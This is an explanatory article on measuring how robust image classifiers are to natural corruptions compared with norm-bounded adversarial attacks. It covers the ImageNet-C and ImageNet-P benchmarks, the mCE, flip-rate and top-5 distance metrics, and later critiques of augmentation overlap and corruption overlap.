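# Measuring the Robustness of Image Classifiers to Natural Perturbations

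## How natural perturbations differ from norm-bounded attacks

An image classifier is a program that gives a photograph one label from a fixed list, such as "toucan" or "submarine". Engineers train a neural network to do this on a large set of labelled images, then judge it by its test accuracy, which is the share of images held back from training that it labels correctly. Robustness is how well the classifier keeps that accuracy when images change in ways that should not affect the correct label. A natural perturbation is a change of this kind that arises without an adversary, such as fog, dim light, camera shake or heavy file compression.

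Much of the research on robustness concerns attacks rather than natural perturbations. In an attack, someone who knows the classifier computes a small change to the pixels that makes it fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, observed that the literature often used "adversarial robustness" and "robustness" interchangeably. *AR2* (2025) treats resistance to attacks and resistance to common corruptions as two separate types. Both involve a modified image and a wrong label, but whether a measurement of one can stand in for the other depends on how the two are defined.

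### Images as lists of numbers

Image classifiers are usually tested on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and the usual score is top-1 error, the share of test images on which the classifier's highest-ranked label is wrong. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) reported a top-1 error of 23.9% on unaltered ImageNet images for ResNet-50, a network used in many robustness studies. For quicker experiments, researchers use CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes.

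A computer stores an image as a list of numbers giving the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 255. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of these numbers. Subtracting one image from another gives a list of differences, and a norm measures the size of that list as a single number. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest difference, ignoring its sign. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, which is the straight-line distance between the images. If four greyscale pixels, all at 100, change to 103, 100, 96 and 100, the differences are 3, 0, −4 and 0, so the ℓ∞ distance is 4 and the ℓ2 distance is 5.

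The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms can rank changes in opposite order. Adding 8 to every value in a CIFAR-10 image gives an ℓ∞ distance of 8 and an ℓ2 distance of about 443. Raising a single value by 200 gives a distance of 200 under both norms.

A norm-bounded attack searches for the worst change to an image within a size limit. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard version. Given an image x with true label y, the attacker finds the change δ that maximises L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖p < ε. L is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the right answer. ‖δ‖p is the size of the change in the chosen norm, and ε is the limit on that size. In practice, attackers approximate the solution with projected gradient descent (PGD). They compute how the loss responds to each pixel value, shift every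 value a little in the direction that raises the loss, trim the total change back to the limit, and repeat. For CIFAR-10, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) uses an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, so no colour value may move by more than 8 steps out of 255.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under such an attack. Measured values tend to be too high, because finding the worst change is intractable in general and a weak attack can miss failures. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models, therefore uses AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks. The ranking still depends on the budget ε. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) varied ε beyond RobustBench's reference value, and 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places under the ℓ2 norm.

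The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which the engineer attacks the current model throughout training and trains it on the resulting images with their original labels.

### Three formal targets

Hendrycks and Dietterich give three definitions side by side. In the table, f is the classifier, P is the probability over ordinary test images x with labels y, c is a corruption (an algorithmic imitation of effects such as blur and fog), e is a much milder perturbation, and b is an attack budget.

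| Target | Definition | Correct means |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption robustness | average over c of P[f(c(x)) = y] | matches the true label |
| Perturbation robustness | average over e of P[f(e(x)) = f(x)] | matches the prediction on the clean image |
| Adversarial robustness | minimum over ‖δ‖p < b of P[f(x + δ) = y] | matches the true label |

Corruption robustness is thus an expected accuracy, and the average should weight each corruption by how often it occurs in the world. ImageNet-C, the benchmark Hendrycks and Dietterich built on this definition, instead weights its 15 corruption types equally.

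Perturbation robustness is the expected consistency of a classifier's predictions under perturbation. It does not depend on the true label y, so a classifier that predicts "toucan" for every photograph scores 100%. The metric is useful for detecting unstable predictions, but only alongside other metrics.

Taken literally, the formula for adversarial robustness applies a single δ to every image in the test set, because the minimum is outside the probability. The standard attack is stronger and picks a separate δ for each image, as in Gilmer and colleagues' formula. Robust accuracy in the literature nearly always refers to accuracy under this per-image attack.

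### Who chooses, what counts as close, how results combine

Between the top row of that table and the bottom row, three things change at once.

Natural perturbations such as fog do not depend on the classifier, whereas an attacker in the standard setting reads the network's parameters and designs the change around them. Gilmer and colleagues note that any procedure that ignores the defender's model produces a fixed distribution of images, so the defender can collect samples from it and train on them. If the procedure depends on the model, retraining the model changes the attack, so there is no fixed distribution to sample. Goodfellow (2018), who coined the term "adversarial example", defines it by the attacker's intent to cause a mistake and adds that the change need not be small.

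A small change can also greatly reduce a model's accuracy without an attacker. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested an ImageNet model on images with severe Gaussian noise, which randomly shifts every pixel value. The model was 57% accurate when they added the noise in memory. It was 10% accurate on the public benchmark's files with the same corruption, which had also been JPEG-compressed, although people can hardly see the difference between the two versions.

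A norm ball, the set of all images within distance ε of an original, poorly matches the set of images people see as the same picture. Most viewers will miss a one-pixel sideways shift in a photograph, yet Gilmer and colleagues note that for most images this is a large perturbation in any ℓp norm. This happens because pixel values change sharply at edges. When a row of values 0, 0, 255, 255 shifts to 0, 0, 0, 255, one value changes by the full range. Conversely, images at equal ℓ2 distance from an original can look almost identical to it or badly spoiled. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) also describes a difference in form: adversarial perturbations are typically high-dimensional noise without meaning, whereas fog and blur have a structure that extends across the whole image.

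The last difference is in how results are aggregated. An average over perturbations estimates how often the classifier will fail in the long run, while a worst-case measure records whether any allowed perturbation, however rare, makes it fail.

These choices are independent of one another, and researchers have mixed them. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) collected neighbouring video frames that human reviewers had judged similar, and scored each group by the classifier's worst prediction, a metric they call pm-k accuracy. Nobody designed those frames to fool a model or used a norm to decide which were close, but the score is still a worst case. Shankar and colleagues point out that their metric becomes ordinary adversarial robustness if the set of similar frames is replaced with the set of all images within an ℓp ball.

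Gilmer and colleagues tested the model with the best defence then known against ℓ∞ changes on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They tried lines of random orientation across each digit until the model misclassified it, which took a median of six tries. The attack required no knowledge of the model's parameters and was not bounded by any norm, but it left the digits readable.

### How far apart two video frames are

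How often does a natural perturbation land inside a norm ball? Gu, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness*, measured this on YouTube clips. They took 10,000 pairs of frames 66 milliseconds apart and computed the ℓ∞ distance within each pair. The mean was 213 on the scale from 0 to 255, with a standard deviation of 49. As a typical attack budget they used 16, a value from earlier work on defences, and only 1.6% of the pairs lay within it. They then looked at the pairs on which a model failed, meaning that it classified one frame correctly and its neighbour wrongly. Under 0.01% of those lay within the budget. (Their abstract has the looser figure that 99.9% of the brittleness lies outside it.)

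Consecutive video frames look nearly the same even though the mean ℓ∞ distance between them is 213. The ℓ∞ norm measures only the largest change in any one of the many values in a frame. If a dark edge moves one pixel across a bright background, or a glint on a car door vanishes, a single value can change by 200, which makes the distance between the frames 200 even if every other value is identical. The ℓ∞ distance therefore does not measure how much a typical pixel changed, how different the frames would look to a person, or how far apart they are in the ℓ2 norm.

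These distances do limit what a robustness guarantee can cover. Suppose a classifier were provably correct everywhere within an ℓ∞ distance of 16 of every frame it classifies correctly. The proof would cover 1.6% of these ordinary frame pairs and almost none of the failures that Gu and colleagues observed in real models. It would not apply to frames beyond that distance, where adversarial training could help, hurt or make no difference. Finding out which requires an experiment on the frames themselves.

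If failures were equally likely at every distance, about 1.6% of them would fall inside the perturbation budget. Far fewer do, so natural changes that small rarely do harm. An attacker with the same budget does a lot of harm by choosing the direction of the change. Shankar and colleagues object that no human reviewed the frames in the failing pairs, so fast motion may have changed what some of them show.

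### Which target matters

By 2018 there was a large literature on defences against small perturbations, much of it justified on security grounds. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or system whose attacker would need to make changes that nobody could notice, and found no compelling example. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing matches do try to evade automatic matching, but they crop the video or film a television screen, which their viewers do not mind. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any lighting.

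In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits unmodified images until the model misclassifies one. Many defences raised the error rate on clean images, which made the defended model easier to fool in this way than the undefended one. Reported robustness to norm-bounded attacks had also proved unreliable, as a small group of researchers had shown that 18 published defences were weaker than claimed. Gilmer and colleagues recommend that security papers start from a realistic account of what the attacker can do, and they regard error on transformations held out from training as a more reliable, though limited, measurement.

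Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, disagrees in the same paper. He argues that the ordinary test set does not represent deployment either, and that the number of errors in image space matters little for security, which depends on whether an attacker can find errors easily and repeat them. He would weigh accuracy on clean images against accuracy under attack by estimating how often an attacker is present. If a defence loses l points on clean images and gains g points under attack, it improves overall accuracy when the attacker is present more than l/(l + g) of the time. In the example that the paper reproduces, this threshold is 7.1% for a defence called adversarial logit pairing. A year later, Hendrycks and Dietterich described the same defence as bypassed, so the true g was smaller than the measured one and the threshold was presumably higher.

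Worst-case testing can also be justified without assuming an attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) lists defending against a real adversary, estimating worst-case behaviour in the world, and tracking progress towards human-level perception as reasons to test this way. Its examples are a spam filter, which faces real adversaries, and a self-driving car's vision system, where the aim is to estimate worst-case behaviour; the two need quite different evaluations. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) defends adversarial risk as a simpler proxy for worst-case risk in high-stakes uses.

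Where attackers exist and can reach the input, the argument for testing against them seems unanswerable, though the test should allow what those attackers would actually do. The argument for using norm-bounded attacks as a proxy for natural perturbations is weaker. A worst case is only as relevant as the set of changes it covers, and Gu and colleagues' frames show that a small ℓ∞ ball contains little of ordinary visual change. A car maker worried about rare bad outcomes would do better to take the worst case over fog, glare and motion.

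### Errors in random noise and adversarial examples

Ford and colleagues nevertheless argue that the two research programmes have the same goal. Their argument starts from the error set, the set of all images the classifier gets wrong. Corruption robustness is the chance that a randomly corrupted image falls outside this set. Adversarial robustness is the chance that a clean image lies more than ε from the nearest image in the set. Because both measures depend on the same set, they should constrain each other.

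For a linear classifier, the error rate under Gaussian noise exactly determines the distance to the nearest error. The boundary between right and wrong is a flat plane at some distance d from the clean image. Noise with standard deviation σ in each value moves the image in every direction, but only the movement perpendicular to the plane matters, and it is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If a fraction μ of noisy copies end up on the wrong side, then d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.1, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error lies at an ℓ2 distance of 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image lies at a distance of σ times the square root of 3,072, or 5.54. So even a linear model that classifies 99% of these noisy copies correctly must fail on a well-chosen change less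 than a twentieth as large, which shows that this gap can arise without any strange property of neural networks.

Real networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues tested whether the linear prediction holds for them. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the model misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. Across several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models of the time, most images fell close to the linear prediction, though individual images can depart from it. For one panda photograph, 0.1% of noisy copies were classified as "miniature poodle". Under the linear model, that rate puts the nearest poodle error at distance 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. An attack that could target any class found an error at 0.024.

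They also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds for any model, whatever the shape of its error set. If a classifier errs on a fraction μ of noisy copies, with μ below one half, then the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). This bound applies only to attacks that start from images with Gaussian noise. For attacks that start from clean images, the evidence comes from the experiment.

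The link with Gaussian noise gives researchers a simple way to check defences. Several defences that only appeared to work, because they obstructed the attacker's gradient calculation, also failed to improve robustness to Gaussian noise, so a noise test would have exposed them. The link is less consistent for other perturbations. Ford and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model did worse than the ordinary one on fog and contrast loss, scoring 55% against 85% at the most severe contrast setting. The link can also fail for noise itself, as an adversarially trained MNIST model resisted small attacks but did no better in noise. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) tested a wider range of common perturbations in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* and concluded that the two kinds of robustness are independent. *On the Effects of Adversarial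 Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) reports both a trade-off and conditions under which adversarial perturbations help with shifted data.

A more recent experiment, in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), seems at first to contradict Ford and colleagues. It used vision transformers, a newer family of networks, with an internal bottleneck of varying width. As the bottleneck narrowed, accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images fell from 77.2% to 50.2%, in step with clean accuracy. Adversarial robustness was low at every width.

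The linear formula suggests why both findings can hold. The distance to the nearest error grows very slowly as errors in noise become rarer. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% increases that distance only from 2.3σ to 3.1σ, and at one error in a million it is still only 4.8σ. In the CIFAR-10 example, 4.8σ is 0.48, less than a tenth of the distance to a typical noisy copy. A classifier could therefore make far fewer errors on random noise, a real benefit to someone photographing in poor light, and still be almost as easy to attack.

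## Testing with synthetic corruptions

To estimate how often a classifier fails on poor photographs, a tester needs thousands of them with known labels. An easy way to get them is to corrupt good photographs with software and keep the original labels. Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C this way. Each corrupted image has a clean counterpart, so the tester knows that any extra errors come from the corruption and not from harder subjects.

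### Fifteen corruptions at five severities

ImageNet-C starts from ImageNet's validation set, 50,000 labelled photographs not used for training. Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 corruption types to it, each at five severities, which makes 75 corrupted copies of the set. The table lists the types with results for two networks. AlexNet, from 2012, is the baseline, and its column gives the average error over the five severities. The last column gives ResNet-50's corruption error, which is its error as a percentage of AlexNet's.

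| Group | Corruption | What it imitates | AlexNet's average error (%) | ResNet-50's corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise | poor light | 88.6 | 80 |
| Noise | Shot noise | light arriving in discrete particles | 89.4 | 82 |
| Noise | Impulse noise | bit errors | 92.3 | 83 |
| Blur | Defocus blur | a lens out of focus | 82.0 | 75 |
| Blur | Glass blur | a frosted window | 82.6 | 89 |
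| Blur | Motion blur | a fast-moving camera | 78.6 | 78 |
| Blur | Zoom blur | a camera rushing towards the object | 79.8 | 80 |
| Weather | Snow | falling snow | 86.7 | 78 |
| Weather | Frost | ice crystals on a lens or window | 82.7 | 75 |
| Weather | Fog | fog | 81.9 | 66 |
| Weather | Brightness | changing daylight | 56.5 | 57 |
| Digital | Contrast | lighting conditions and object colour | 85.3 | 71 |
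| Digital | Elastic transformation | stretching of small regions | 64.6 | 85 |
| Digital | Pixelation | an enlarged low-resolution image | 71.8 | 77 |
| Digital | JPEG compression | lossy file storage | 60.7 | 77 |

Hendrycks and Dietterich also varied the corruption within each severity level where possible, so that no two images share the same fog cloud. They made smaller versions of the benchmark for faster experiments, including CIFAR-10-C.

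Researchers may train classifiers on ImageNet's training set and any other data before the test. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 test corruptions, however, and ask researchers to state whether they did so. They discourage it because earlier studies had found little transfer between corruptions, with networks trained on one kind of blur performing poorly on other kinds. A good score after such training would therefore overstate a network's robustness to corruptions it was not trained on. Training with other distortions, such as uniform noise, is acceptable, as is the usual random cropping and mirroring. Researchers can tune a method before the final test on four additional corruptions: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and saturation.

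Small preprocessing details can change how models rank. ImageNet-C images are stored at 224 by 224 pixels, the size most ImageNet networks expect. *RobustBench*, a ranking by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, used to enlarge them to 256 pixels and crop them back to 224. When it dropped this unnecessary step in May 2022, the top two models on its ImageNet corruption list swapped places.

### From 75 error rates to one score

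For each corruption c, the tester adds up the classifier's top-1 errors at the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet. This is the corruption error:

CE(c) = [E₁(c) + … + E₅(c)] / [A₁(c) + … + A₅(c)]

Here E₁ to E₅ are the errors of the classifier under test, A₁ to A₅ are AlexNet's errors, and the result is a percentage. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the unweighted average over the 15 corruption types.

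ResNet-50's 15 corruption errors in the table average 76.9, while Hendrycks and Dietterich report an average of 76.7. The difference comes from rounding, since the published errors are whole numbers and their average can be off by as much as half a point.

ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7 means that it makes about three-quarters as many errors as AlexNet, not that it gets 76.7% of corrupted images wrong. Multiplying each corruption error by AlexNet's error on that corruption gives ResNet-50's actual error rate, which averages about 61%. Scores can exceed 100. SqueezeNet, a very small network, scored 104.4, and a classifier that got every image wrong would score about 129.

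A classifier can lower its mCE simply by being more accurate on everything, clean images included. To see how much it loses when the images get worse, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract the clean errors, E₀ and A₀, before dividing:

Relative CE(c) = [(E₁(c) − E₀) + … + (E₅(c) − E₀)] / [(A₁(c) − A₀) + … + (A₅(c) − A₀)]

(They print the formula without the inner brackets, but one gets their published values only by subtracting the clean error at every severity.) The relative mCE is the average over the 15 types.

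The two measures differ sharply on elastic transformation. ResNet-50's corruption error of 85 corresponds to a raw error of 54.9%, compared with AlexNet's 64.6%. But ResNet-50's error rose 31.0 points from a clean error of 23.9%, while AlexNet's rose only 21.1 points from 43.5%. The ratio of these increases is 1.47, and the published relative corruption error is 146. Over all 15 corruption types, ResNet-50 has a relative mCE of 105.0, slightly worse than AlexNet's, which is 100 by definition. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that corruption robustness itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet, and that the improvement in mCE mostly reflected better accuracy.

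Like perturbation robustness, relative mCE can be very good for a useless classifier. One that always predicts "toucan" has a relative mCE of 0, although its mCE is about 129. A low relative mCE therefore means little without the clean error. The two scores are most informative when a model improves on both while its clean accuracy stays the same or falls. For instance, DenseNet-121 had a higher clean error (25.6%) than ResNet-50 but a lower mCE (73.4) and relative mCE (92.8).

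Averaging over varied corruptions also helps identify methods that improve performance on some corruptions but worsen it on others. Hendrycks and Dietterich tried applying a denoising algorithm to each image before classification. The algorithm should have barely changed clean images, but the mCE rose from 76.7 to 82.1. They suggest that it also removed fine detail from images with little or no noise, and that the losses on other corruptions outweighed the gains on noise.

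### What dividing by AlexNet's errors does to the ranking

Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a classifier's error on each corruption by AlexNet's because some corruptions are harder than others. The division also gives the corruptions unequal weight. One extra percentage point of error on brightness, where AlexNet averages 56.5%, adds 1.77 points to the brightness corruption error. One extra point on impulse noise, where AlexNet averages 92.3%, adds only 1.08 to the impulse noise corruption error. Brightness, JPEG compression and elastic transformation therefore count for more in the mCE than they would in a plain average, and the noise corruptions count for less.

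This can reverse the order of two models. Suppose a new model's error rate is 4 points lower than an old one's on impulse noise, 3 points higher on brightness, and the same on everything else. Its average error is lower, but its corruption error falls by 4.3 points on impulse noise and rises by 5.3 on brightness, so its mCE is higher and it ranks below the old model. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any baseline will do, even one that is always wrong, which would turn the mCE into the plain average. Any baseline puts the scores on a common scale, but models with similar scores can switch order when the baseline changes.

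The mCE is still the right number for comparison with the many papers that report it. Raw accuracy is better for estimating how many images a system will mislabel, or when the test set has no established AlexNet figures. It is also easier to reweight by how often each corruption occurs. For example, a company that knows its cameras operate in fog one day in ten can give the raw error on fog a weight of one tenth, without AlexNet's error on fog affecting the result.

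### Flips between nearly identical images

ImageNet-C images can be so heavily corrupted that misclassifying them may be excusable. Hendrycks and Dietterich built a second benchmark, ImageNet-P, to test perturbations so slight that the prediction should not change. They generated sequences of more than 30 frames from each validation image. The sequences cover ten types of perturbation: Gaussian noise, shot noise, motion blur, zoom blur, snow, brightness, translation, rotation, tilt and scale. In a translation sequence, for example, the image shifts sideways by one pixel per frame.

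The flip probability is the share of comparisons in which the predicted class changes. For m sequences of n frames each:

FP = (number of frames whose prediction differs from the reference frame) / [m(n − 1)]

For eight of the ten perturbation types, the reference frame is the previous frame. Each frame in these sequences differs slightly from the previous one, so comparing the two measures the effect of a small perturbation. Comparing with the first frame would measure the effect of larger changes, because the picture may have moved 30 pixels by the end of the sequence.

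The frames for the two noise types have no such order, because each is the clean image with weak noise added independently. Frame 12 is no closer to frame 11 than to frame 25. The reference is therefore the clean image. Two noisy frames typically differ from each other by √2 times as much as either differs from the clean image, so comparing neighbours would test a larger change than intended.

A classifier's measured instability depends on which frame each prediction is compared with. Suppose a classifier labels five frames toucan, toucan, pelican, pelican, pelican. Comparing each label with the previous one gives one change in four comparisons, a flip probability of 25%. Comparing each with the first label gives three in four, or 75%. For the sequence toucan, toucan, pelican, toucan, toucan, the figures would be 50% and 25%. Comparing consecutive frames therefore penalises flickering more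 than a lasting change of label.

A classifier's flip rate is its flip probability divided by AlexNet's, as with corruption error, and its mean flip rate (mFR) is the average of its ten flip rates. ResNet-50's mFR was 58.0. Its flip rate on translation was 44, meaning 44% of AlexNet's flip probability of 11.01%, so its label changed on about 4.8% of one-pixel steps, or about one and a half times on average as a photograph moved 30 pixels. The smaller ResNet-18 changed its label on 15.6% of steps when the image changed slightly in scale.

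Some products show the user five suggestions, and their order can change even when the first stays the same. The top-5 distance measures this by counting how many places the top five classes move between the two images, ignoring movement beyond the edge of the list. Swapping first and second place gives a distance of 2, because both classes move by one. If the sixth-ranked class replaces the fifth, the distance is 1, however far the old fifth falls. Reversing the whole list gives 12. For each of the ten perturbation types, the tester averages the distance over all comparisons and divides by AlexNet's average. The mean of the ten results is the mean top-5 distance (mT5D).

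Flip rate and top-5 distance can rank networks differently. Batch normalisation, a common training aid that rescales a network's internal signals, lowered the mFR of the VGG-19 network from 66.9 to 65.1 but raised its mT5D from 78.6 to 80.5. It also cut the mCE from 88.9 to 81.6, so whether it made the network more robust depends on the measure. Plain VGG-19 had almost the same top-5 distance as ResNet-50 (78.6 against 78.3), although it did much worse on ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich take this to suggest that corruption robustness and perturbation robustness are distinct, though larger networks of the time improved on both.

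In a test on the smaller Tiny ImageNet edition, adversarial logit pairing, the defence that attackers had bypassed, cut prediction flips by 41% relative to the same network without it. A defence that fails against attacks can therefore still make a classifier's predictions more stable under ordinary small changes.

### Training that resembles the test

Most methods that later raised ImageNet-C scores rely on data augmentation, training on randomly altered copies of the training images. Researchers usually excluded the 15 test corruptions from these alterations, as the rules suggest. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, argue that this is not enough, because an alteration can resemble a test corruption without using the same algorithm.

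In their first, small demonstration, they trained several CIFAR-10 models, each with one kind of image alteration, and tested them all on motion blur, which none had seen in training. Models trained with translation, shear or rotation did much better than one trained on clean images, while models trained with colour changes gained nothing. The training procedure overlaid several altered copies of each image, and a stack of slightly shifted copies looks like a blur.

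To measure resemblance in general, they used the last hidden layer of a network trained without special augmentation, which converts an image into a list of features. They describe any transformation by the average change it makes to those features over 100 images. The distance between a way of augmenting and a test corruption is then

minimal sample distance = min over sampled augmentations a of ‖F(a) − average F(c)‖

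where F(a) and F(c) are those average changes for an augmentation a and for samples c of the corruption, and the norm is ℓ2. They took the minimum over 100,000 sampled augmentations instead of comparing averages, because a network needs few examples. When they trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, the error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of impulse noise had dropped almost to zero.

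They then built 512 augmentation schemes from all combinations of nine simple alterations, trained a model with each, and compared the scheme's distance from each corruption with the model's error on it. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation was above 0.6, so models tended to make fewer errors when the augmentation was closer to the corruption. Brightness was an exception, perhaps because it varies so much between images that the features describe it poorly.

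If resemblance explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions that resemble nothing in training. Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions and kept combinations that were about as hard as ImageNet-C for an ordinarily trained model. They then selected the ten types furthest from ImageNet-C in the feature space they used. They fixed the selection method before seeing results for any augmentation method. The resulting set, ImageNet-C-bar, includes checkerboards, sparkles, concentric sine waves and the rippled light seen through water. The table gives the average percentage errors of ResNet-50 models and the gains over the baseline calculated from them.

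| Training method | What it does to training images | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | default alterations only | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | applies learned combinations of simple alterations | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | repaints them in other visual styles | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
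| AugMix | blends several chains of simple alterations | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian | adds noise in square patches | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| ANT | adds noise from an adversarially learned distribution | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | distorts an internal representation of the image | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | both | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

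Patch Gaussian and AugMix are level on ImageNet-C. On the new corruptions AugMix keeps more than half of its gain and Patch Gaussian keeps an eighth, which drops it below AutoAugment. (The last three methods use ready-made models with different training settings, so their gains over this baseline are less exact.)

The new corruptions are unlikely to be simply harder, since the error of five robust models that do not mainly depend on augmentation rose by at most 1.1 points and in three cases fell by more than two. The resemblance measure is imperfect, however. It places one of the new noises far from ImageNet-C, although Mintun and colleagues themselves find that noise conceptually similar to impulse noise, and it does not explain why Stylized-ImageNet performs worse on the new corruptions.

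The new averages also depend on which corruptions are included. Without that noise and the checkerboards, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, against 57.4% for the baseline. Some of the corruptions, such as concentric sine waves, also rarely appear in photographs. ImageNet-C-bar is a good test of whether a training method generalises to unfamiliar distortions, but a poor predictor of real-world errors. There is some evidence linking ImageNet-C's blur to real photographs. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, 2021) compared it with 1,000 naturally blurry images and found a correlation.

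Mintun and colleagues recommend splitting corruptions the way data is split, using some types for tuning and holding back dissimilar ones for the final test. They consider the four spare corruptions supplied with ImageNet-C poorly suited to this because they look too much like the other 15. In *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks*, Yamada (2022) asked whether robustness carries over from classification to detecting and outlining objects, and came to a similar suspicion that existing augmentation methods might be overfitting to ImageNet benchmarks.

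### Corruptions that measure the same thing

Of ImageNet-C's 15 corruption types, three are noises and four are blurs. If a network that is robust to one noise is robust to all three, the benchmark counts the same robustness three times. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) introduces a way to check for this overlap.

They define a model's robustness to a corruption as R, its accuracy on corrupted images divided by its accuracy on clean ones. For two corruptions c1 and c2 they train three copies of the same network: a standard one on clean images, m1 with c1 added to its training images, and m2 with c2 added. The overlapping score is

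O = max{0, ½ × ([R(m1, c2) − R(std, c2)] / [R(m2, c2) − R(std, c2)] + [R(m2, c1) − R(std, c1)] / [R(m1, c1) − R(std, c1)])}

Each fraction measures how much of the benefit of training on one corruption can be gained by training on the other instead. Suppose the standard model has a robustness of 0.4 to both corruptions, and training on either one raises robustness to that corruption to 0.9. If training on c1 raises robustness to c2 to 0.7, the first fraction is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. If training on c2 raises robustness to c1 only to 0.6, the second fraction is 0.4. The score is the average of the two, 0.5. Identical corruptions score 1, and two corruptions score 0 if training on either one does not improve robustness to the other.

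Laugros and colleagues calculated the overlap between every pair of ImageNet-C corruptions, using a 100-class subset of ImageNet and two architectures. The calculation required thirty trained models and two weeks on one graphics processor. The pattern of overlaps was very similar for both architectures. The noises overlapped strongly with one another, and all the corruptions that damage fine texture (noises, blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression) showed significant overlap.

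They then split the benchmark into the eight corruptions with the most overlap (three noises, four blurs and pixelation) and the other seven. They also looked for corruptions with no overlap with ImageNet-C and found two. "Border" paints the edge of the image a single shade, and "obstruction" covers a square somewhere in the image. The table gives corruption errors, so lower is better.

| Model | Eight overlapping corruptions | Other seven | Border | Obstruction |
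|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

All four methods improve more on the first set than on the second. ANT gains 21 points on the eight corruptions in the first set and 5 on the seven in the second, so roughly five-sixths of its improvement in mCE comes from noises, blurs and pixelation. Laugros and colleagues attribute the difference to the imbalance of the benchmark, which the methods' developers had used as a reference. That is plausible, but ANT trains on noise, so it would probably do best on noise whatever the benchmark. Whether the imbalance is a fault also depends on the use, since four kinds of blur may be about right for a camera on a shaking drone.

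The results in the last two columns are harder to dismiss. Three of the four methods made the network worse at handling a covered patch or a painted edge, and DeepAugment, the best on both halves of ImageNet-C, was the worst on both of these corruptions. Its mCE would therefore be a poor reason to choose it for a camera that often captures half-hidden objects. Laugros and colleagues suggest adding a corruption to a benchmark only if it overlaps with none already there. Following this rule strictly would leave one noise and perhaps one blur, and the test would no longer distinguish a moving camera from a badly focused one.

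### Stored files and hand-set severities

Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the ImageNet-C images as lightly compressed JPEG files. An image with Gaussian noise therefore also carries a little JPEG compression, the combination on which Ford and colleagues' model did so badly. Testers can instead download clean images and corrupt them in memory during the test. ImageNet-C's project page, as reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms, states a strong preference for the stored files because they give every tester identical images. Mintun and colleagues corrupted their images in memory and warn that the choice affects results, especially for corruptions with fine-grained detail. Either method is defensible, but scores from one are not comparable with scores from the other, so a report needs to state which it used.

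Hendrycks and Dietterich set the five severity levels of each corruption by hand, without a scale common to all types, and describe the range as running from negligible to "pulverizing". Severity 3 of brightness is therefore not comparable to severity 3 of impulse noise. Averaging the score over the five levels gives them equal weight, as if they were equally frequent, but fog is unlikely to be distributed that way anywhere. Using five fixed levels also leaves parts of the visible range untested.

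Mintun and colleagues chose the severities of ImageNet-C-bar so that an ordinarily trained model would make as many errors on average as on ImageNet-C. This makes the two benchmarks comparable in difficulty, but it bases the strength of a corruption on one network's errors, which may not match what a person would call severe.

If testers publish all 75 error rates with the average, readers can drop the severities they consider unrealistic or weight the corruptions by how often they expect them. RobustBench's software already saves these separate results for CIFAR-10-C.

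### Current leaderboards

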